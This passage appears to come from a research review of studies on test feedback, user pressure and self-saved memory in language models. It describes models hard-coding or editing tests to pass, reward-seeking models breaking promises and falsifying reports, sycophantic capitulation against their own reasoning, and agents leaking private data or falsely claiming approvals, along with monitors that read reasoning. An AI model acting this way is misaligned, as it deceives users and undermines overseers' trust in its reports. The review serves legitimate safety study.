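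Drift was the most common type for most of the models, making up 40% to 70% of harmful revisions. GPT-5 classified the revisions, and its labels matched the researchers' on 47 of 50 examples. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model often takes a wrong test as evidence that it misunderstood the problem. Many of these revisions would then be honest mistakes about which source to believe, even though they raise the score and make the code worse at the task. Drift is also harder for a reviewer to catch than a special case, because the new code can look like a reasonable attempt at a slightly different problem.

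### Learning when to distrust feedback

COBALT is primarily a training method. Chen and colleagues recorded a model's successive attempts at programming problems, along with the test feedback, and cut the records off partway. They trained small models to write the next program and rewarded them for passing the tests. The feedback in these records was generally correct, so models could learn that following it earns reward. The ordinary training in the table was a round of training on single attempts, followed by this method.

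It made Qwen3 8B a better programmer, but it also increased the number of harmful revisions.

| Version of Qwen3 8B | Hard-coding | Overfitted logic | Drift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 73 | 67 | 89 | 229 |
| Ordinary training | 435 | 171 | 249 | 855 |
| Training with swapped tests added | 15 | 6 | 64 | 85 |

Hard-coding accounted for most of the increase and became the leading type, an exception to the general pattern of drift.

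The jump from 229 to 855 probably overstates how much more vulnerable the model became. A revision counted as harmful only if the new program passed all the correct public tests as well as the wrong one. Models that program better meet that condition more often, which helps explain why GPT-5 had more harmful revisions than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (879 against 698) despite its higher accuracy. The change was much smaller when measured by accuracy. Eight revisions lowered Qwen3 8B's accuracy by 4.0 percentage points before training and 5.5 after it. However, accuracy may understate the harm, because a program with a special case for one input can still pass hidden tests that don't use that input.

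To remedy this, Chen and colleagues added examples with false feedback to the training data. They made these examples by rerunning the programs in their records against swapped tests and replacing the original messages with the false ones that resulted. Harmful revisions fell to 85, and the model's accuracy now rose over repeated revisions even though half the tests were wrong. The method helped a second model, R1-Distill 8B, less. Its harmful revisions fell from 196 to 119, and its accuracy rose at first but ended below where it had started.

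Training a model to distrust feedback could also make it ignore good advice. The check for this was how often Qwen3 8B's next program passed the test the model had just seen.

| Problems | Training | Followed correct feedback | Followed false feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Ordinary | 65.3% | 15.4% |
| All | With swapped tests | 51.5% | 2.1% |
| Those the model could often solve | Ordinary | 74.8% | 13.5% |
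| Those the model could often solve | With swapped tests | 74.4% | 1.6% |

On problems within its ability, the model learned to reject false feedback with almost no loss in performance. Performance suffered on harder problems, where the model was less able to tell a bad test from a bad program. In 50 examined cases where it failed to follow correct feedback, it had usually tried but made the wrong edit. In some of the problems it never solved, its reasoning attributed the failure to the test. On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming problems, accuracy after eight revisions fell only slightly, from 38.0% to 37.4%.

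### Impossible tests and permission to stop

The models in the swapped-test experiment could only revise their programs. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) also gave agents access to the tests. It altered the tests in two coding benchmarks so that at least one contradicted the written specification, which meant that any agent that passed all the tests must have cheated. The strictest prompt told agents to stop and explain if they found a flawed test, and not to write code just to pass it.

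Agents often cheated on tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs. GPT-5 cheated in 76% of tasks when the researchers changed the expected output of one test, and in 54% when they added a test that contradicted another. Claude models mostly edited the tests, which the prompt forbade. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of tricks, such as returning different outputs for the same input depending on how many times a test had called the code.

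Allowing several submissions, with feedback on each failure, slightly raised the average cheating rate on impossible tasks with contradictory tests, from 33% to 38%, and raised the average success rate on ordinary tasks from 80% to 83%. The extra submissions solved about 15% of the ordinary tasks that a single submission left unsolved, and led to cheating on about 7% of the impossible tasks where there would otherwise have been none.

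Part of this increase may come from agents having more chances to cheat, as in the checklist experiment. The comparison may also understate the effect of feedback, since agents with programming tools could run the tests themselves before their first submission. Either way, most of the cheating occurred without repeated submissions, so feedback between submissions mainly worsened an existing problem in this setting.

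Instructions made a much bigger difference. On a set of shorter programming problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% under the strictest one. The strictest prompt lowered o3's cheating rate from over 85% to 33%. The four prompts made no statistically significant difference to performance on the original problems. The strict wording helped less on the longer SWE-bench tasks, where GPT-5 cheated 66% of the time under a looser prompt and 54% under the strict one.

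On those longer tasks, agents cheated less when they could stop and ask for help. In the main experiment, an agent that had identified a bad test still had to continue taking turns and receiving failure messages. Zhong and colleagues then let the agent send a short message asking for human help, which ended the task at once. GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. The option reduced performance on ordinary tasks only slightly.

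Restricting access to the tests also reduced cheating. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated successful cheating but made agents worse at the original tasks. Making them read-only restored that performance and stopped agents from editing the tests, but agents could still use the other tricks.

These models are all from 2025, but newer ones still game tests. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an organisation that tests frontier models. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same basic harness. The model used its intermediate submissions to cheat by extracting information about the hidden tests. The evaluation doesn't show whether failure messages made the model more inclined to cheat.

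### Acquiring a tendency to please the grader

How strongly a model pursues a score during deployment depends partly on what its training rewarded. Højmark and colleagues study reward-seeking, the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes a grader rewards. A grader is any process that scores the model's outputs. Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking, because a reward-seeking model behaves well when it believes the grader rewards good behaviour.

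This makes the trait hard to detect. A model disposed to help its user and a model disposed to seek a high score will act alike as long as the grader rewards helpful work. To tell the two apart, Højmark and colleagues changed a model's beliefs by fine-tuning copies of it on invented documents, such as news articles and training manuals. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. In the other's, the grader rewards honesty, while the leadership demands finishing the task at any cost.

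The documents had to describe a conflict between the grader's preferences and someone else's. If they had described only the grader's preferences, a model might have assumed that its developers shared them and complied for the developers' sake. An early version of the method had this problem.

The researchers then gave both copies a coding task in which the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although it needs the tool to finish. If $G$ is what the grader rewards and $D$ is what the developer wants, the measure of reward-seeking is

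$$P(\text{broken promise} \mid G = \text{completion},\, D = \text{honesty}) - P(\text{broken promise} \mid G = \text{honesty},\, D = \text{completion}).$$

They applied this to copies of OpenAI's o3 saved early and late in a reinforcement learning run that was meant to improve its capabilities and included no safety training.

| Copy of o3 | Broken promises when the grader rewards completion | Broken promises when the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
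|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late copy was more honest than the early one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and far less honest when it believed the opposite. Training had made it follow the grader more closely in both cases. An evaluator who tested the late copy only when it believed honesty was rewarded would have concluded that training had improved its honesty. The same pattern appeared in a second task, which the model could complete only by falsifying reports.

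The trend also held for choices with no moral content, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 coding evaluations, the late copy sided with the grader over users, developers and an invented EU law more than the early copy did, though the increase was clear on some evaluations and uncertain on others. Its preferences among users, developers and the law changed much less, so it had not simply become generally more obedient to authority. Højmark and colleagues considered whether later copies just absorb the documents better, or recall them more often because they reason for longer, and concluded that neither explanation was enough.

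Training a model to cheat on tests had a similar effect. In gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, the average gap in favour of the grader on one point of coding style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. In Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15.

The o3 results come from a single training run, and the released model also had safety training, which may have changed its behaviour. The beliefs came from fine-tuning, so the experiment doesn't measure how a frozen model responds to scores in its context. A more reward-seeking model would presumably respond more strongly to such scores. In one transcript, a user asked a late copy of o3 for an odd number, but stray text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model tried to satisfy the grader instead of the user.

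Højmark and colleagues kept the grader's preferences out of the prompt in their main measurements because a capable model may recognise a conflict between those preferences and the user's as a test. When they showed GPT-5.5 such a conflict, it reasoned that this was a test and wrote code in the style the user preferred. A newer model that does not pursue a high score in a laboratory may therefore be following its user, or it may have inferred that the evaluator rewards following the user.

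## Do users' reactions over a long conversation make a model more sycophantic?

Most conversations have no test or grader, so the user's reaction is the closest thing to a score. Thanks, complaints and repeated objections all stay in the model's context. When the user is mistaken, these reactions are misleading because they favour wrong answers over correct ones.

### Capitulation and warranted updating

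Suppose users challenge two models, A and B, 100 times each. The invented figures below show how the models respond.

| | Model changes its answer | Model keeps its answer |
|---|---|---|
| User is wrong and gives no good reason (40 challenges) | Capitulation: A 5, B 30 | Justified firmness: A 35, B 10 |
| User is right or brings sound evidence (60 challenges) | Warranted update: A 55, B 30 | Stubbornness: A 5, B 30 |

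Both models changed 60 answers. Nearly all of model A's changes were justified, but model B gave way to three quarters of the mistaken users and rejected half of the correct ones. Counting changed answers would therefore not show that model B was more sycophantic.

SycEval, a benchmark that Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues published in 2025, tests models on mathematical and medical questions and then disputes each answer, with rebuttals ranging from a plain contradiction to a made-up citation. It reports changes from wrong to right separately from changes from right to wrong, but its overall sycophancy rate includes both, so a model that corrects a mistake is also counted as sycophantic.

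Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, repeated the test on 400 questions with GPT-5.6 Luna. With GPT-4o as the grader, 93 replies to the strongest rebuttal counted as sycophantic, but in 46 of those the model had changed a wrong answer to a right one. When the researchers regraded the same replies with Gemini 3.8 Flash, only 40 counted as sycophantic. Their own judge classed 20 of those 40 as not sycophantic. The researchers read those 20 and found nine valid corrections and eleven correct answers that the grader had misread.

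FIGS is also a benchmark, with 500 scenarios in which a language model plays the user and sends five messages to the model being tested. Its rules require that model to resist pressure but update on evidence. In the paper's running example, a manager wants the model to agree that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. The model should keep saying that nobody has shown intent if the manager only insists, but change its view if the manager produces a verified message in which the colleague admits it. FIGS scores sympathy separately, so a model can acknowledge the manager's frustration without being marked as sycophantic.

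Eight models from 2026 were sycophantic in 26% (Grok 4.6) to 64% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of the 390 conversations that tested for sycophancy. On average, they gave way to pressure in 33% of those conversations. No model broke the rule about updating on evidence, so they erred only towards sycophancy. These rates probably overstate everyday sycophancy, because the researchers built two versions of each scenario and, when DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed only one, kept that one.

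Pulipaka and colleagues also report that 94% of the failures came after the model's first reply, and conclude that sycophancy builds up over a conversation. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because four of the five replies come after the first, so 80% of failures would fall there if they were spread evenly. A model also can't abandon a position before it has stated one.

### Two weeks of real conversations

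Jain and Park used real conversation histories instead of simulated ones. For two weeks, 38 students at US colleges took their everyday questions to the study's chatbot, which ran on GPT 4.1 Mini and kept each student's messages in a single conversation. On average, each student sent 90 messages and built up a history of about 34,000 tokens.

The researchers then gave five models ten requests for personal advice, with and without these histories. They adapted the requests from Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as "agreement sycophancy" if it did not even suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

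They also tried a memory profile as context, meaning a summary of the user that a model extracted from the history. In another condition, the context was a set of synthetic conversations on factual and writing tasks, matched in length to the real histories but containing nothing about the user. The table gives each model's rate of sycophantic answers without context, then the estimated change in percentage points.

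| Model | No context | Synthetic conversations | User's history | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9 | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | no increase reported | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no increase reported | no significant change | no significant change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15 | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +5 | +4 | +16 |

Much of the effect of the raw histories seems to come from having any long context. The effect on GPT 4.1 Mini was about as strong with conversations unrelated to the user as with the user's own, and the same was nearly true of Gemini. The figures for Llama are less reliable, because it often produced gibberish with long inputs and the researchers had to exclude 55% of the synthetic contexts and 38% of the real ones.

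Length can't explain the effect of the memory profiles, which condense the same history but affected three of the models much more than the full history did. Knowledge of the user might explain it, but the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and Park suggest that this instruction may matter more than the information. How accurately a model could describe a user's personality was not significantly related to how sycophantic its advice was.

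The study can't show whether users' reactions contributed to the sycophancy, because no condition kept the questions and answers while removing the praise and complaints. The other models may also have imitated GPT 4.1 Mini, the most sycophantic of the five models without context, whose replies filled the histories.

Knowledge of the user did matter for what Jain and Park call perspective sycophancy, reflecting a user's viewpoint too closely. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each proposed policies on ten political topics, and the students rated on a four-point scale how close each proposal was to their own views. Adding the history made no significant difference on average. But when a model could describe a student's politics very accurately, its proposals were about a quarter to half a point closer to the student's views than when it could infer nothing. Whether this is a fault or useful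 personalisation depends on what the user wanted.

OpenAI took a similarly mixed view of memory in 2025. After withdrawing an overly flattering version of GPT-4o, it wrote in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* that users' saved memories made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad increase. Later that year, it acknowledged in *Helping People When They Need It Most* that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. That statement was about the model's safety training, including how it responds to people in crisis, not sycophancy in particular.

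### Up to 25 turns of disagreement

*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured how long models keep a correct position against a user who never accepts it. Claude Sonnet 5 played the user, who sincerely believed something false and met every reply with a new argument. It could choose from 24 tactics, such as citing a trusted source or saying that the correction was hurtful. Each conversation started with a question that assumed either a factual error or a stereotype about a group of people. It ended when the tested model asserted the false claim as a general truth, or after 25 turns.

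| Model | False fact: gave way by turn 5 | By turn 25 | Stereotype: gave way by turn 5 | By turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The false-fact columns include the 2% to 8% of questions where even the model's first answer did not state the correct fact. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the replies, including its own, though its verdicts matched a human annotator's on 88 of 100 sampled turns.

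Tang and colleagues suggest that models resisted stereotypes better because safety training penalises endorsing them, while no comparable training teaches a model to hold on to a fact. The user in SPINE is always wrong, so a model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score, and the test doesn't distinguish firmness from stubbornness.

These rates are cumulative, like those in the checklist experiment, so they would rise even if the conversation history had no effect. Among the false-fact conversations in which it had not already given way, Claude Sonnet 5 gave way in 34% during turns 6 to 10, but only 7% during turns 21 to 25. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the share fell from 27% to 17%. The risk of giving way therefore did not grow as the objections accumulated. However, the questions on which a model was weakest drop out early, which could hide a growing effect of pressure on the others.

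What the user said clearly affected how often models gave way. By turn 5, DeepSeek gave way on 50% of false facts in the full test, where the simulated user adapted its replies, and on 20% when the user followed a fixed script. Across all the conversations, models weakened their position after 44% of emotional appeals and after 20% to 26% of other kinds of challenge. On false facts, they did so after 80% of appeals to pity. The simulated user chose its own tactics, so it may have turned to emotional appeals when the model was already wavering.

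Most models seem to have still had the correct answer when they gave way to the user. In the four tested models with visible reasoning, that reasoning still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the turns where they gave way. In one conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weight, and DeepSeek kept disagreeing until turn 12. On that turn, its reasoning described agreement as a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but its reply agreed with the user and omitted the correction.

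### Whether models recover

SPINE stops at the first full surrender, so it can't show whether a model would later have reversed it. Partial concessions, in which the model stopped stating the correct fact but had not yet asserted the false one, often went no further. On false facts, Claude Sonnet 5 avoided full surrender in 21 of the 39 conversations where it partially conceded, but Gemini did in only 3 of 22. On stereotypes, Claude avoided it in 47 of 53 and Gemini in 34 of 53. Tang and colleagues found that the models that resisted best were also more likely to return to the correct position afterwards.

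SycEval is also relevant to persistence, because a model can keep its changed answer through several escalating rebuttals. But the user never stops pushing back, so a model that keeps yielding may be responding to each new rebuttal rather than sticking to its first concession. A test of entrenchment would have the user drop the subject, then ask a neutral question that depends on the disputed fact.

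### Invented evidence

In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) ran 1.2 million trials with five open-weight models and 500 medical questions. In some trials, the user's first message contained the question and a false claim. In the others, the model answered the question first, and the user then challenged it with the same claim. They kept only the challenges to correct answers. They also varied whether the user cited invented sources.

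| Sources the user cites | Gave in when the claim came with the question | Gave in when the claim came after a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.99% | 8.69% |
| One invented article | 2.53% | 6.63% |
| Invented guidelines and an expert consensus | 3.08% | 5.67% |

Models gave in nearly three times as often overall when the challenge came after their answer, even though they had just answered those questions correctly. But SycEval had found more sycophancy when the false claim came in the first message, so the pattern may depend on the models or the wording of the challenge.

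Surprisingly, invented evidence made models more likely to give in when it came with the question but less likely when it came later. To explain this, Ping and colleagues examined the written reasoning of two models. When the evidence came with the question, the models had to assess it while working out their answer. When it came later, they had already answered, and they spent more of their reasoning on the user's claim and sources (24% of sentences, up from 18%). In a pair of matched trials, Qwen3 235B recognised a fake citation as implausible when it came after the answer, but made up an author and a method for the study when the same citation came with the question.

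A citation also gives a model something specific to check, unlike a bare contradiction. However, the rate didn't drop for every model. Citing one invented article reduced Mistral Small's rate after a correct answer from 14.8% to 4.6% but raised Qwen2.5 72B's from 7.9% to 12.6%.

Reasoning did not always keep the models from giving in to a challenge. Those that spent little of their reasoning on their previous answer gave in less than 2% of the time, while those that spent more than 40% of it on that answer gave in about 77% of the time. In the running-total experiment, reasoning helped because the models recalculated and ignored their old answers. Dwelling on an earlier answer may make a model more likely to abandon it, but it could also be that a model already about to concede writes more about its supposed mistake.

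Models also gave in more readily to users who claimed to be physicians, with odds of giving in after a correct answer 2.6 times as high as for laypeople. Deferring to a doctor is often sensible, but models gave in to 6.3% of challenges even in the half of trials where the system prompt contained the verified answer.

Each of these conversations had only one challenge, so they don't show how models react to a long series of challenges.

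### Users learn too

A conversation can become more one-sided even if the model's behaviour stays the same, because the user is learning from it. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of this, built to explain cases in which people became convinced of outlandish ideas after long chats. The Human Line Project, a support group, has documented almost 300 such cases.

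The simulated user is unsure whether a claim is true and starts at 50%. Each round has three steps:

1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to current belief. Someone who is 70% sure of the claim asserts it 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence, each of which points to the truth 60% of the time. An impartial reply reports one of them at random. A sycophantic reply reports whatever best supports the opinion the user has just stated, even if the chatbot has to make it up.
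3. The user takes the report at face value and updates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence.

Each report multiplies the user's odds on the view it supports by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Once the false view has received 12 more supporting reports than the true one, the user is over 99% sure of the false view. A small early lean toward the false view makes the user more likely to state it, which brings more support for it. When every reply was sycophantic, half of the simulated users reached 99% confidence in the falsehood within 100 rounds. Even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, significantly more users did so than with an impartial chatbot.

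The chatbot's tendency to flatter never changes in these simulations. It endorses a false belief more and more often, but only because the user keeps stating that belief. Comparing its responses to identical statements with and without the conversation history would show no difference.

Requiring the chatbot to be truthful reduced the problem but did not remove it, because the chatbot could still choose which facts to mention. When the user states the false view, at least one of the two pieces of evidence supports it 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²), so a truthful sycophant presents evidence for it in 64% of those rounds, compared with 40% for an impartial chatbot.

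Simulated users were also misled much less when they were warned that the chatbot might be sycophantic and estimated how often it was. These users were misled most by moderately sycophantic chatbots, because they soon noticed constant flattery and discounted it. A chatbot that said only true things but chose them selectively was harder for them to detect than one that made things up, and it misled them more.

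The chatbot is the only source of evidence in these simulations, while real people can ask someone else. On the other hand, real people reason less carefully than the simulated ones. The simulations show that a spiral can happen without any irrationality, but not how often.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) makes a related argument about examples. Suppose a user thinks a hidden rule is "even numbers in ascending order", when the rule is really "any numbers in ascending order". A chatbot that picks examples to fit the user's guess might offer 4, 8, 10 and then 6, 12, 20. A user who takes these for a fair sample becomes more confident with each example, but gets no closer to the real rule.

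*Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) reports that real users also form habits. The study covered about 140,000 chatbot sessions from 7,955 people in 2023 and 2024, and separated what people asked for from how they phrased it. Regular users kept bringing new kinds of task, but after about five sessions they had settled on two to four ways of phrasing their requests. Users who said "please" in their first five sessions used it in 29% of later sessions, compared with 2.5% for other users.

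Some people are more polite than others, and the researchers' statistical adjustment can't fully separate that from the effect of early experience. They also looked only at the first message of each session and did not measure sycophancy. If the finding holds for opinions as well as phrasing, a user who gets flattering answers early on may not think to ask in a way that would bring criticism. Users' habits were not completely fixed, since people started experimenting again when they moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

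### Simulated users in evaluations

FIGS and SPINE both use language models to simulate users, so the same test can be repeated on many assistants. Li explains that this can mislead evaluators because a simulated user may respond to the model differently from a real one. The model's next reply then answers a different message, and the gap between the simulated conversation and a real one can grow with each turn.

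In a simplified version of Li's analysis, let $\gamma_P$ be how strongly a user's next message depends on the model's last reply, and $\gamma_M$ how strongly the reply depends on the message. A small difference in one reply changes the reply $n$ turns later by a factor of

$$(\gamma_P\,\gamma_M)^n.$$

After ten turns, about a tenth of the difference is left if the product is 0.8, but the difference has grown sixfold if the product is 1.2. Li proves that when the product is above 1, the statistical uncertainty in a comparison between two assistants grows exponentially with conversation length. Longer tests can then be less informative than short ones, unless they include many more users.

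The choice of simulated user affected results more in SPINE than in FIGS. In SPINE, replacing Claude Sonnet 5 with the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 as the user lowered DeepSeek's rate of giving way on false facts from 92% to 75%. In FIGS, sycophancy rates were stable across three simulated users, but this doesn't show that those users behave like real people, who can lose interest, change their minds or leave.

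Users who leave could also distort a live trial. Suppose users who want agreement abandon a frank assistant after its first criticism but stay with a flattering one. The frank assistant's later conversations would be with people who put less pressure on it, so it would look even less sycophantic than it is. The flattering assistant might also get more approval per conversation, because its remaining users like flattery. Li recommends reporting what users asked for alongside how well each model answered.

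### Asking for honesty

Instructions can greatly reduce sycophancy. Pulipaka and colleagues reran FIGS with a system prompt that told the models to put accuracy first. GPT-6 Astra's sycophancy rate fell from 27.4% to 3.1%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 64.4% to 7.4%. The effect held through all five replies even though the simulated user kept pushing.

Alongside this improvement, Gemini ignored or misrepresented what users had shared about themselves more often in the scenarios that tested sympathy (41.8% of the time, up from 5.5%). A third prompt, which asked for both accuracy and warmth, cut sycophancy by roughly half or more in all four models tested, with almost no coldness, although the researchers had tuned it by hand against their own scoring rules.

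A user who asks for blunt criticism gives a similar instruction, which stays in the context for the rest of the conversation. But it might influence the model less than a system prompt does, and the user's later reactions may contradict it. For example, a user might ask for honest comments on a business plan and then object to every one. None of these studies tested whether the request or the objections influence the model more, or whether a complaint about flattery changes the model's answers on the next task.

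Noticing a chatbot's flattery doesn't always protect the user. Chandra and colleagues describe two men whose transcripts show that they came to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy but continued to spiral. The paper also cites studies in which some people became more sceptical once they noticed the flattery, while others accepted or even liked it.

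## What happens when lessons are saved to memory and reused?

When a user talks a chatbot into a wrong answer, the mistake usually affects only that conversation. A self-evolving agent rewrites its own instructions, memory or tools based on experience, so the same mistake can carry over into later conversations.

### The reflect-and-save cycle

Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026), in *SEABENCH*, describe the process as reflection followed by promotion:

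1. The agent attempts a task and receives feedback.
2. It reflects, writing down what it has learned.
3. It promotes the useful part of that note to a lasting file.
4. The harness loads the file in later tasks.

The agent can save a lesson in its instructions, its memory or its tools. The instructions are in the context for every task. The memory holds records and summaries, along with rules for what to keep and retrieve. A tool is code or a written procedure that the agent can call without working through the problem again.

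Saved lessons can improve an agent's performance. In *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025), agents that kept a growing playbook of strategies outperformed strong baselines by 10.6% on agent tasks and 8.6% on finance tasks. The method edits individual entries because repeatedly rewriting the whole playbook loses detail.

Saved lessons can also reduce the number of tokens an agent uses on repeated tasks. In *SEA-Eval*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2026) had agents perform the same task several times. One framework, GenericAgent, cut its token use by about 68%. Another, OpenClaw, barely improved, and its token use rose when unrelated tasks came in between.

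### From a benefits form to a dinner note

In SEABench, an agent running Grok 4.3 managed the records of a fictional user, Alice Chen. It saved a permanent instruction to include her full member ID, group number and employer in all benefits, insurance and reimbursement tasks. Those details are useful on an insurance form, but when Alice later asked for a casual note telling her friend Bob that she might be late for dinner, the draft included her insurance numbers, bank account number, balance and latest salary payment. A paired agent with no saved lessons handled the same request safely.

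The saved rule can't fully explain the disclosure, because Alice asked the agent to include complete member IDs and banking details. The rule covers only paperwork and doesn't mention bank accounts. At most, it made the agent more likely to follow a request it should have questioned.

An agent using Kimi K2.5 misbehaved with less encouragement. It had saved a rule to assume that the standard limits on delegated authority apply when something needs approval. Alice then asked for an email telling a vendor that its record was still waiting for follow-up from procurement. In its reply, the agent stated that internal approvals were complete and that Finance and Legal had cleared the matter.

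### Better at tasks, worse on safety

SEABench contains 48 sequences of tasks like these. The sequences combine the three places to save a lesson with four areas of life and work and four kinds of harm: privacy violations, carrying information or rules into the wrong context, stating guesses as facts, and skipping safeguards such as authorisation. In each sequence, the agent can save lessons during five tasks. The researchers then turn off saving and give the agent five safety tests, all of which it could complete without doing harm.

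While it was learning, the agent could make up to three attempts and saw feedback on whether it had completed the task. Das and colleagues scored safety separately and never showed the agent those scores, so the feedback rewarded completing tasks regardless of how safely the agent did so.

The researchers ran the sequences with Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.6 Luna, for a total of 720 safety tests. Agents that had saved lessons completed 47.2% of the tasks, compared with 35.7% for paired agents that had not. Completion rose in eight of the nine combinations of model and place where lessons were saved. It fell by 12.5 percentage points when Kimi K2.5 saved tools, because the tools it wrote were less useful on other tasks. The agents with saved lessons failed 43.9% of the tests on safety, while the paired agents failed none.

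The 43.9% measures how often a search for failures succeeded. A program rewrote each test up to five times to find a version that the evolved agent would fail and its pair would pass. A failure counted only if the pair had behaved safely and a judge model traced the failure to a saved change, so the zero is a result of the design. The gap between the two figures therefore doesn't estimate how much evolution increases failures in ordinary use.

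Counting all the versions that the search tried gives a better comparison. Evolved agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32.2%), and the agents paired with them failed 833 (24.3%). The paper also reports how many versions only one of the two agents failed, and the rest of this table follows from these figures.

| | Pair failed | Pair passed |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved agent failed | 591 | 514 |
| Evolved agent passed | 242 | 2,088 |

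More than half of the evolved agents' failures occurred on tests that the paired agents without saved lessons also failed. In 242 cases, only the agent without saved lessons failed. The remaining difference of about eight points probably still overestimates the difference in ordinary use, because each rewrite was meant to produce a test that only the evolved agent would fail.

Some of the tests also refer to the saved lesson directly. In one, the user asks the agent to apply its "standing preference" for reconstructing missing records, a preference the paired agent had never saved. Failing such a test shows that a bad rule can take effect when a user appeals to it, but it is weaker evidence that the agent would have applied the rule unprompted.

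### Instructions, memory and tools

Agents failed most often when they saved their lessons as tools. The middle column below covers only Kimi K2.5, the one model whose full reasoning the researchers could read. Another model marked each risk in that reasoning, such as an unsupported claim, and checked whether Kimi K2.5 corrected it before answering. The last column gives the results of a monitor built on these annotations.

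| Where the agent saved lessons | Safety tests failed | Risks left uncorrected, pair → evolved agent | Harmful outputs the monitor caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 38.8% | 27.0% → 32.0% | 90.0% |
| Memory | 37.1% | 21.5% → 55.3% | 88.9% |
| Tools | 55.8% | 34.9% → 52.6% | 54.8% |

The failures also tended to differ depending on where the lesson was saved. In the instructions, a rule containing "always" or "all future" often took priority over the safety rules already there. In memory, a lesson often lost the details of when and where it applied. In a tool, the fault could become part of the code. For example, one agent wrote a hiking-trip coordinator that hid booking references only if the caller switched redaction on.

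The monitor reads the agent's reasoning before the harness releases the answer. A classifier flags suspicious patterns, and a language model then checks whether a risk is still active in the final plan. The monitor caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It did worst on tools because an agent's reasoning can look harmless when the fault is in the code the agent calls.

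The monitor also depends on access to the full reasoning, but Grok 4.3's was encrypted and GPT-5.6 Luna provided only short summaries. Those summaries showed slightly fewer active risks in evolved agents than in the agents paired with them, although GPT-5.6 Luna's evolved agents failed 30.0% of the safety tests.

### Lessons from harmless tasks

Even memories of harmless tasks can make an agent less safe. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents build up memories from harmless web and household tasks, then gave them harmful requests. All seven models tested carried out more of these requests with the memories than without.

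Longer inputs might explain this, so the researchers also replaced the memories with extra text of the same length in the system instructions. The table shows the share of harmful requests the agents carried out.

| Model | Web: no memory | Web: with memory | Web: extra text | Household: no memory | Household: with memory | Household: extra text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0% | 51.0% | 38.0% | 21.2% | 27.9% | 23.4% |
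| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0% | 22.0% | 17.0% | 30.1% | 36.8% | 26.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0% | 64.0% | 49.0% | 24.5% | 32.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0% | 51.0% | 41.0% | 25.3% | 27.9% | 22.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0% | 79.0% | 68.0% | 15.6% | 24.5% | 16.0% |

The extra text had little effect, so the content of the memories must matter. Zhao and colleagues read the cases where a memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most of these memories described how to carry out a task, sometimes with steps that are harmless in one setting and dangerous in another, such as lighting a fire. A memory built only from completed tasks contains no example of an agent refusing one. Retrieving more memories at a time made the agents even less safe.

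However, part of the increase came from the agent becoming more competent. In 18% to 39% of the household cases, depending on the model, the agent had been unable to carry out the harmful request without the memory, which mainly helped it format its output correctly.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) found a larger change in a coding agent that used Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent spent three rounds repairing ordinary software and summarising its strategies. With those strategies in its context, it refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%. It produced working harmful code for 20.6% of the requests, up from 0.6%.

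An agent can also become less safe by changing how it organises its work. Shao and colleagues used an automatic method to improve a coding agent's workflow, and the resulting workflow generated three answers and combined them. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The combining step tended to favour the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request could also be the most dangerous.

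### One good rating

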